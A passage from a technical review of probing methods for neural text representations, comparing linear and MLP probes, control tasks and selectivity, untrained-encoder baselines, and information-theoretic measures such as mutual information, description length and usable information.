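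Longer vectors do not always help either. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged BiLSTM-max, its probing scores improved if it was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not if it was trained to translate. Wang, Zhang and Yu (2023) found in *On the Dimensionality of Sentence Embeddings* that the best length is usually shorter than an encoder's default.

Eger and colleagues recommended comparing encoders at equal length and reporting results for at least logistic regression and an MLP. They also argued for the MLP because people who use embeddings in real systems would probably put a stronger classifier on top. They had little evidence that rankings change with the classifier, and called this an open issue. They knew of only one example, an encoder that gained 3.4 points from an MLP while InferSent gained 2.2.

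Recent papers that reuse Conneau and colleagues' tasks still use different classifiers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses linear probes, while *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) uses an MLP with 100 hidden units and *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses one with 128. Scores from papers like these aren't directly comparable, even when the task has the same name.

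### Varying the classifier and the training data together

A year later, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested how stable encoder rankings are. They ran seven encoders on nine English tasks, six of them from Conneau and colleagues' set. They used four classifiers: logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and naive Bayes (which treats each number in the vector as independent evidence). They trained each classifier on six dataset sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences.

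For each task, every combination of classifier and training size gives seven scores, one per encoder. The researchers measured agreement between two combinations by correlating their scores, then averaged the correlations over the nine tasks. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

The correlation between logistic regression and the MLP averaged 0.79 over all pairs of training sizes and was 0.48 for the worst pair. Correlating the encoders' ranks instead of their scores gives almost the same result, with an average of 0.78 and a low of 0.53. These figures slightly understate the agreement because the researchers counted statistically weak correlations as zero, which with only seven encoders means any below about 0.55.

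The 0.79 correlation reflects both the hidden layer and training size, since most pairs compare a linear classifier trained on one amount of data with an MLP trained on another. When only the training size changed, logistic regression's scores correlated with each other at 0.81 on average and the MLP's at 0.84. Switching between the two classifiers therefore changed the results only slightly more than changing the amount of data did. Naive Bayes was the outlier, with an average correlation of only 0.20 with logistic regression.

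In 2017, *How to evaluate word embeddings?* reported a similar effect of training size for single words. It compared GloVe vectors with 100 and 300 dimensions. The average rank of the shorter vectors worsened from 1.8 when the classifier had seen little data to 2.3 by the end of training.

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych looked for the most dependable combination of classifier and training size. For each task, they found the ranking of encoders that agreed best, on average, with the rankings from all the combinations. They scored each combination by how closely it matched that ranking, with a maximum total of 9 across the nine tasks. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences came first with 7.6, and the best MLP settings scored 7.0. Across the classifiers, 2,000 and 100,000 sentences were the least stable sizes, although 100,000 is SentEval's default.

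The researchers rightly warn against mistaking this region of stability for a "region of truth". The score measures agreement with the other settings tested, and medium-sized training sets will naturally give results closer to the others than the smallest or largest sets do. If they had tested sizes from 50,000 to a million, the most stable size would probably have been larger. And if most of the classifiers failed to detect the same information, the ranking they agreed on would reflect that failure.

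The researchers' later results weaken the case further. When they applied roughly the favoured setting to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the scores mostly had little or no correlation with the English ones. Real differences between the languages may explain this, but the researchers say the low correlations also cast doubt on the stable region.

Regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small, can also matter, even if the classifier stays linear. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) used probes to rank models of DNA sequences, and the rankings held up when they replaced logistic regression with a nonlinear probe. They then varied only the strength of logistic regression's penalty, over a 10,000-fold range. With full training data, the rankings under different penalties correlated at 0.77 on average and 0.44 at worst.

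Most of that disagreement came from extreme settings. Even so, one model's score rose from 0.42 to 0.61 (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) with the same vectors and a linear classifier both times. A study that reports "a linear probe" without stating the penalty therefore leaves part of the probe's capacity unspecified.

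## Control tasks: does the probe read the representation or learn the task?

An MLP may outscore a linear probe because it learned more of the task from the training labels, not because it extracted more information from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang built a test of how much a probe can learn from the labels, and their results are the strongest case against large probes.

### Random labels for words

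Their probes classify single words in context. ELMo produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and the probe predicts the word's part of speech from that vector, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task keeps the vectors and the tags but makes the labels meaningless:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags coming up more often.
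3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels and test it on new sentences.

A control task might label "lamp" as a past-tense verb everywhere it appears. ELMo wasn't trained on these labels, so its vectors can't contain them. The probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and using the label it learned for that word. It has to guess the label of any word absent from its training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is rather trivial, because a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it as well as any method can.

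On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one.

These figures show that the MLP could have reached a high score by memorising, but they don't show that it did. Memorising would certainly have helped. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that giving each word its most common tag from the training data is right 89.9% of the time on the same corpus. The remaining seven points or so of the MLP's score are harder to explain by memorising single words, because they require information about the context or, for unfamiliar words, about spelling, which ELMo also processes.

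The two probes also made different mistakes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often labelled it correctly as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the MLP's fine distinctions come from the probe and not from ELMo.

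### Why the simple probe for word pairs is bilinear

In their other task, the probe has to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "The keepers carried the oil", the head of "keepers" is "carried" and the head of the first "the" is "keepers". The probe scores every word in the sentence as a possible head. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

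A linear probe on the two concatenated vectors cannot do this task. Let h_i be the vector of the dependent word and h_j the vector of a candidate head. The linear score is

s(j, i) = u·h_j + v·h_i + b

and the probability that word j is the head of word i is

e^(u·h_j + v·h_i + b) / Σ_k e^(u·h_k + v·h_i + b) = e^(u·h_j) / Σ_k e^(u·h_k)

The factor e^(v·h_i + b) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities then don't depend on i, and every word in the sentence gets the same predicted head. In the example, the best choice is "carried", which is right for "keepers" and "oil" but wrong for both articles. The score is additive, as in the six-sentence task, but here softmax removes one of its terms.

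Hewitt and Liang therefore chose a bilinear probe as the simple one. Its score is h_jᵀA h_i, where the matrix A has a weight for every pair of entries, one from each vector. A large weight can connect "is a noun" in the candidate with "is an article" in the dependent, so different words can get different heads. *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* (2016) uses a similar score to parse sentences. Its bilinear term captures how well a specific pair fits together, and it adds a linear term for how likely the candidate head is to have any dependents.

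Even in the best-known argument for simple probes, the simple probe for a task about a pair multiplies the entries of one vector by those of the other. The argument therefore does not support using a linear classifier on concatenated vectors for such tasks.

For the control task on heads, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than the grammar.

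In discussing default settings, the paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7. In the results table, that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which randomly sets some of the probe's inputs to zero during training. With default settings, the bilinear probe's selectivity is 7.3 points higher than the MLP's, not the 17.4 that the text implies.

A representation can encode a property even when selectivity is negative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity throughout the training of two language models. Selectivity for a word's distance from its head and for its depth in the grammatical tree rose steadily but stayed negative. Both properties depend on context, while the control labels depend only on the word's identity, which a probe can easily read from the vectors.

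### Smaller layers, weight decay and dropout

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make the probes more selective without losing accuracy on the real task. The table gives the main results. A linear probe of rank 10 first reduces the vector to ten weighted sums, then computes its answer from them. Weight decay penalizes large weights.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
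| Part of speech | Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
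| Heads | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Heads | MLP, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP, dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Heads | MLP, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units worked well, lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12.2 on the random ones. The right amount of weight decay also helped, especially on heads, but finding it took a search. Training on fewer sentences made probes more selective on parts of speech, but on heads it lowered real accuracy too much.

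Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did little to improve the selectivity of MLP probes. It helped the linear probe, and it helped the bilinear probe a great deal. Early stopping barely affected selectivity on part-of-speech tagging but improved it for MLPs on dependency head prediction.

Two rows of the table isolate the effect of nonlinearity. The rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with 10 hidden units both reduce ELMo's 1,024 numbers to ten weighted sums and then choose among 45 tags, so both have about 10,700 weights. The only real difference is the ReLU that the MLP applies to the ten sums. It raised accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6% on the random labels, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% on the real ones. The small MLP also memorised better than the full linear probe, which has more than four times as many weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much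 a probe can memorise.

The results on heads are a weaker argument against MLPs. Hewitt and Liang accept that MLPs scored higher there and conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the grammatical information in ELMo. The evidence for this is mixed. With weight decay, the bilinear probe reached 91.0% and slightly outscored the MLP with one hidden layer. An MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units scored higher still, at 92.8%, but its selectivity was only 3.0.

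### Untrained encoders as a baseline

Running a probe on an untrained encoder also shows what the probe can do by itself. Zhang and Bowman did this a year before control tasks appeared. They froze a recurrent network with random weights and trained an MLP with 1,000 hidden units to predict parts of speech from its vectors. They compared this network with others trained on up to 63 million sentences, and varied how much labelled data the MLP received. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of each network, including an autoencoder trained to reproduce its input sentence.

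| Encoder | All labelled data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Autoencoder | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Each word's most common tag, no encoder | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within three points of the language model and beat the autoencoder. With 1% of the data, it fell 20 points behind the language model and below the word-by-word baseline.

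Zhang and Bowman suspected that an MLP with plenty of labels identifies the neighbouring words from the vector and memorises which tags go with which combinations. To check, they trained MLPs to name a nearby word from a single vector, and the MLPs did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with vectors from any trained one. The trained networks preserved less information about the exact neighbouring words, so their higher tagging scores must come from something else, most plausibly grammar.

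An untrained encoder can score high because random weights can preserve most of the input, and a strong enough classifier can learn the task from that. Its score doesn't show that training taught the other encoders nothing. The useful measure is the gap between trained and untrained encoders under the same classifier, though this gap can also vary with the classifier. Hewitt and Liang replaced the part of ELMo that processes context with an untrained network and kept its trained word vectors. ELMo's first layer beat this version by 0.9 points on parts of speech with a linear probe, but by only 0.2 with an MLP. On syntactic heads, it led by 9.8 points with the bilinear probe and 6.0 with the MLP.

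In these cases, the larger probe hid part of what training had added. But on the earlier clause-order task, the larger probe made training on translation look more useful than a linear probe did, so neither kind of probe is a safe default for measuring the effect of training.

### Control accuracy also depends on the vectors

The argument for selectivity assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters randomly reset. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would be the same for both models. Instead, it fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the random one with an MLP probe, and from 48.8% to 35.8% with logistic regression.

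They were comparing these probes with their own method, which has no separate classifier. It keeps GPT-2 frozen and trains a set of vectors to place in front of the text, so that the model itself outputs the answer.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
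| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting looks like the worst of the three methods on one standard control, selectivity, and the best on another, the random model. With a random model, prompting scored close to the 12.6% it would get by always choosing the most common tag, so it learned almost nothing without a trained model.

The table is less reliable for comparing the two classifiers, because Li and colleagues gave logistic regression only GPT-2's last layer but gave the MLP a learned mixture of all 12. Part of the MLP's 4.5-point lead on the real tags may come from the extra layers.

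Hewitt and Liang had already relied on control accuracy varying between representations. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than its first on parts of speech, 96.6% against 97.2%, but its selectivity was higher, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that the first layer does better partly because words are easier to identify from it. Their untrained network was the easiest to memorise from, with a control accuracy of 75.7%, but the random GPT-2 was much harder to memorise from than the trained one. The results probably differ because the untrained network still had ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 had no trained weights.

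The objection does not refute the comparison between linear and MLP probes on ELMo, since both received the same vectors. But it does mean that selectivity depends on the encoder as well as the probe. A difference in selectivity between two encoders may reflect how well each preserves word identity, which has little to do with how well it represents grammar.

### Passages do not recur

Control tasks work for words because the same words appear in training and test sentences, so a label memorised in training helps at test time. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) extended the idea to pairs by giving each pair of words a random label, and noted that these labels are harder to learn because there are more pairs than words. Whole sentences rarely recur, and sequences of six sentences almost never do. Chen and colleagues also made sure that no document or conversation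 contributed to both the training and test sets of Discourse Coherence.

Random labels for passages would therefore not measure capacity. A classifier could memorise all 10,000 training passages and still score 50% on new ones. With a control accuracy of 50%, selectivity on Discourse Coherence would be 2.0 points for the linear classifier and 11.0 for the MLP. The larger classifier would look more selective only because it scored higher on the real task.

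Several recent papers have run into this problem. Wang and colleagues also probed for the frequencies of short word sequences, with no sequence in both the training and test sets. The control probe did worse than always predicting the average, so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences of symbols, and control accuracy on one yes-or-no task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes for how often a letter occurs in a word and argues that control tasks do not apply when no test word appears in training.

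High selectivity is not reliable evidence that a representation encodes a property if the control task was impossible to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, however, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

A useful control has to attach random labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied such a control to a language model's internal states as it reasons step by step. A probe could exploit a state's position in the chain, so the control gave each position its own random label. Broad subjects recur in Wikipedia passages, so one could sort the subjects at random into two groups and train the classifier to predict whether all six sentences come from the same group. Success on new passages would show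 that the classifier can learn an arbitrary comparison from the training labels.

### Controls for Discourse Coherence

Learning a comparison is the real concern on this task. Testing on new passages catches a classifier that memorised its training data, but not one that learned a general rule, such as "look for a vector unlike the other five". Since the encoder processed each sentence separately, making the comparison is the classifier's job. The mistake would be to credit the encoder with the whole result. To find the encoder's share, researchers need to run the same classifier on vectors that involve less learning:

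- **Averaged word vectors.** The baseline encoder started from GloVe word vectors. Averaging those vectors for each sentence would show how well the hidden layer does with the words alone.
- **An untrained encoder.** The same recurrent network with random weights, on top of the same word vectors, would show what training on neighbouring sentences added.
- **The same MLP for every encoder.** The hidden layer, the training passages and the search for good settings should all stay the same.

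Running each of these with and without the hidden layer would also help. If averaged word vectors also gained nine points from it, the gain would be little evidence of what the baseline had learned about discourse, but it would still show that a linear classifier misses information about how the sentences relate.

Results on single sentences suggest that these controls would be hard to beat. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence vectors by running trained word vectors through random, untrained networks, then tested them with logistic regression on ten practical tasks. The best random method for each task trailed InferSent by 1.7 points on average and beat Skip-thought by 0.4, although Skip-thought was handicapped by older word vectors. Training mattered more for word order, with Skip-thought scoring 69.4% at detecting swapped words and the best random network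 62.9%.

The control's vectors must also be the same length as the encoder's. When Wieting and Kiela used a random matrix to turn word vectors of 300 numbers into sentence vectors of 4,096, accuracy at classifying questions rose from 81.5% to 88.8% with no encoder training. They recommend comparing encoders with the same word vectors, vector length and classifier settings. For the DiscoEval baseline, the averaged vectors would need 2,400 numbers, because otherwise the hidden layer would have eight times as many weights for the encoder as for its control.

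Chen and colleagues used the same hidden layer for every encoder on Discourse Coherence, but they reported no scores for an untrained encoder or a plain average of GloVe vectors. Without those scores, we can't tell how much of the 61.0% comes from the encoder's training and how much from GloVe vectors and a classifier that learned to compare them. When they averaged ELMo's word vectors for each sentence, the classifier scored 60.7%, about the same as with the baseline, so averaging apparently preserved enough information to compare sentences equally well. A plain GloVe average might do worse, because ELMo's vectors, unlike GloVe's, already reflect the rest of the sentence.

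## Mutual information and description length as answers to the capacity problem

Controls show how much of its score a probe could have achieved without the encoder's training, but they don't determine how large the probe should be. Two papers from 2020 gave different answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the best-performing probe, whatever its size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also allow large probes, but penalize each one for the effort it takes to learn the task. Both papers measure results in bits as well as percentages.

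### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The argument for large probes starts from entropy, the average number of bits needed to tell someone a label:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

For a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, this is 1 bit. H(T|R) is the entropy that remains for someone who already knows the representation R. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

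Label counts give a good estimate of H(T). The other term depends on p(t|r), the true probability of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities, q(t|r), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r). This average splits into two parts:

average of −log₂ q(t|r) = average of −log₂ p(t|r) + average of log₂ [p(t|r) / q(t|r)]

A probe's cross-entropy is the sum of H(T|R) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because the divergence is never negative, the cross-entropy cannot be lower than H(T|R), and H(T) minus the cross-entropy cannot be higher than I(T;R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, so limiting a probe's capacity can only loosen it.

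In the earlier example with two sentences and two topics, the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the topics determine it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Logistic regression gives every passage a probability of one half. Its cross-entropy is therefore 1 bit, and its lower bound on the mutual information is zero, which is valid but uninformative. A network with two hidden units can bring the cross-entropy close to zero and the bound close to 1 bit.

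*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task" as a false dichotomy, because a probe finds the information in the vectors by learning to predict the labels from them. The paper also questions why selectivity should penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

The researchers accept an awkward consequence of this view, that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can add information about something else, so vectors computed from the sentence cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. They also contain no less if BERT gives every word in every context a different vector, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from the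 vectors. The researchers consider this assumption mild, and they call the search for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under this definition.

The proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as different inputs get different vectors. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show that an encoder learned anything.

### Eleven languages and some impossible results

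The researchers still wanted to know how much a word's context contributes, so they compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. The gain is the mutual information with BERT's vectors minus that with fastText's. In theory it cannot be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word.

They tested a multilingual BERT in eleven languages on two tasks, predicting a word's part of speech and predicting the grammatical relation between a word and its head. For each language and kind of vector, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The table gives the results for three of the languages, in bits.

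| Task and language | H(T) | Remaining with BERT | Remaining with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Relation, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Relation, Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

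BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of H(T). On relations it did better in all eleven, and its largest gain was 12.2%, in English.

The negative gains matter most for the argument about probe size, because the theory rules them out. They appear because each cross-entropy includes a divergence term, and with limited training data the probes came closer to the true probabilities on fastText's vectors than on BERT's. So even the best of 50 large probes partly measured how hard the vectors were to learn from. The researchers reach the same conclusion and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They note that counting layers is not an adequate measure, since an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is large enough.

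### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov offer a measure that includes this difficulty. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, sending a label would take −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. This is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, because training it requires the labels.

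Online coding solves this by training the probe along the way:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of classifier, a random seed, a training procedure and a division of the dataset into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block without using the vectors, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
3. Both train a probe on the labels that Bob now has. They follow the same procedure, so they get the same probe.
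4. Alice uses that probe to send the next block.
5. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

The codelength is the total number of bits:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks, and θᵢ stands for the weights the probe learned from the first tᵢ labels. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block holds 0.1% of the data and the amount sent roughly doubles with each block.

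In a hypothetical example, two yes-or-no tasks each have 1,600 labels, so sending one task's labels without the sentence vectors takes 1,600 bits. The first task needs only one sentence and suits a linear probe, while the second requires comparing two sentences whose vectors are placed side by side.

| Labels sent | Single sentence, linear | Single sentence, MLP | Comparison, linear | Comparison, MLP |
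|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 100 | 140 | 200 | 190 |
| 401–800 | 180 | 200 | 400 | 340 |
| 801–1,600 | 320 | 280 | 800 | 560 |
| Total bits | 760 | 810 | 1,600 | 1,290 |

On the single-sentence task, the MLP predicts better than the linear probe by the last block, using 0.35 bits per label against 0.40. Its code is still longer because it learns slowly and uses many bits on the early blocks. On the comparison task, the linear probe never improves on guessing, so the MLP has the shorter code despite its slow start. Codelength penalises a large probe only if its size makes it use more bits while learning.

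A real linear probe could do even worse on the comparison task. If it memorised its training labels and then made confident wrong predictions on the next block, the labels in that block would take more than 1 bit each to encode.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using ELMo's vectors and the same kind of random control tags. The results below are for an MLP with two hidden layers of 500 units. Layer 0 holds the word vectors ELMo produces before it processes the context.

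| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 170 | 313 |
| 1 | 97.8 | 92.1 | 93 | 547 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 86.5 | 112 | 755 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take almost six times as many bits to encode. Averaged over about 950,000 words, this is 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.58 per random tag. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but they take nearly twice as many bits because the probe needs much more data to learn them.

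Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings and describe codelength as stable. Their conclusion was stable, since the real tags had the shorter code in every setting. Accuracy on layer 0, however, was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten. The codelengths were only partly stable. On layer 1, they ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits for the real tags but from 477 to 790 for the random ones, for which small probes needed the longest codes. All ten probes had at least one hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't compare a linear probe with an MLP.

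A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over the weights, and training produces a new distribution. The codelength is the divergence between these two distributions plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels. A weight takes few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Training removes hidden units that add more bits than they save, so the method arrives at a small probe without anyone choosing its size in advance. A probe that started with two layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags on layer 1, but 272 and 260 for the random tags.

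The two codes correspond to the two remedies that earlier researchers had tried by hand. Hewitt and Liang made the probe smaller, and Zhang and Bowman reduced its training data.

Codelength also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In Voita and Titov's coreference task, a probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It pools the vectors in each phrase, concatenates the results and passes them to an MLP. On layer 1, the trained ELMo scored 92.9% and a version with random upper layers scored 90.7%, while their online codes took 51 and 65 kilobits. On layer 2, however, the two codes gave opposite results. The online code was again shorter for the trained version, but the variational code was shorter for the random version (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8).

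Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on the size of the dataset. In the invented example, suppose Alice has another 1,600 labels to send for the single-sentence task, and they take 0.38 bits each with the linear probe and 0.30 with the MLP. The totals become 1,368 bits for the linear probe and 1,290 for the MLP, so the MLP now has the shorter codelength, although the vectors and task haven't changed. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss that a probe must reach and measuring how hard that loss is to reach.

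### Two reasons for a low cross-entropy

The debate about whether a good score belongs to the vectors or the probe continued in Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rearranged the equations for mutual information into

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

where KL is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. H(T) is fixed by the labels. A low cross-entropy can therefore come from vectors that contain a lot of information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the dichotomy is valid after all.

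The equation supports them when researchers compare encoders, because one may score better only because the probe fitted its vectors more closely. It doesn't support the fear that a large probe can make the vectors seem to contain information they lack. KL cannot fall below zero, so apart from sampling error, no probe can score better on new data than the information in the vectors allows.

Zhu and Rudzicz then compared two kinds of control: randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and randomising the vectors. They showed that when both methods use cross-entropy, their errors have the same form, a difference between two divergences. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each word always gets the same label and the vectors identify the word. This dependence does not affect the choice of probe for a fixed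 encoder, since the information the vectors carry about the random labels is constant, but it can distort comparisons between encoders.

Their experiment gives the equivalence little support. They trained probes using more than 10,000 different settings and correlated the rankings by selectivity with those by information gain. The correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those correlations were just as weak, between 0.06 and 0.18.

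### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Another response is to stop looking for the right probe size and report results for many sizes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that pursuing either accuracy or simplicity alone gives absurd answers. Three of the four also worked on the mutual-information paper, and they stand by its conclusion that accuracy alone reveals only what the sentence contains. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is a vector that just identifies the word, because the simplest probes can use little else.

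They therefore plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for each encoder form a curve, which they summarise by the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume. They measure a linear probe's complexity by the size or rank of its weight matrix, and an MLP's by how accurately it can memorise shuffled labels.

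In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes of any complexity predicted parts of speech more accurately from fastText or simple word identifiers than from BERT. The task was probably too easy, since looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data gave 86% accuracy in English.

When Pimentel and colleagues switched to predicting the whole grammatical tree, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored slightly lower than fastText (0.25 versus 0.27). Whether an encoder appears to add anything therefore depends on the task as well as the probe, and a task that a probe can nearly solve from single words is a poor test of what the encoder adds.

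### Information that a given classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the classifier part of the definition of information. They start with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The family must allow a predictor to ignore its input. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is

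I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(X-informed), with H_V(X-informed) = H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a suitable family of linear predictors for numerical targets, it becomes a multiple of R², the share of variation a linear regression explains.

In the two-topic example, the usable information is zero for logistic regression and close to 1 bit for an MLP with two hidden units. In these terms, *LEACE* proves that the usable information for logistic regression is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

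Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message and its decrypted text contain the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, but a language-processing program can use only the decrypted text. An encoder can likewise make information usable by a linear probe, as CONPONO did when it read sentences in pairs.

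*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the distinction directly to representations, noting that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. The definition removes the need to argue about which probe is correct, but the choice of family still depends on what will use the vectors in practice.

It also assumes that researchers can find the best member of the family, which may take more data than they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the earlier mutual-information account for this reason. Its measure is the information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. This starts at zero for a learner with no examples and no prior knowledge, and can become negative when a learner draws wrong conclusions from a few examples. With unlimited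 data, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's family includes the true probabilities, and usable information otherwise.

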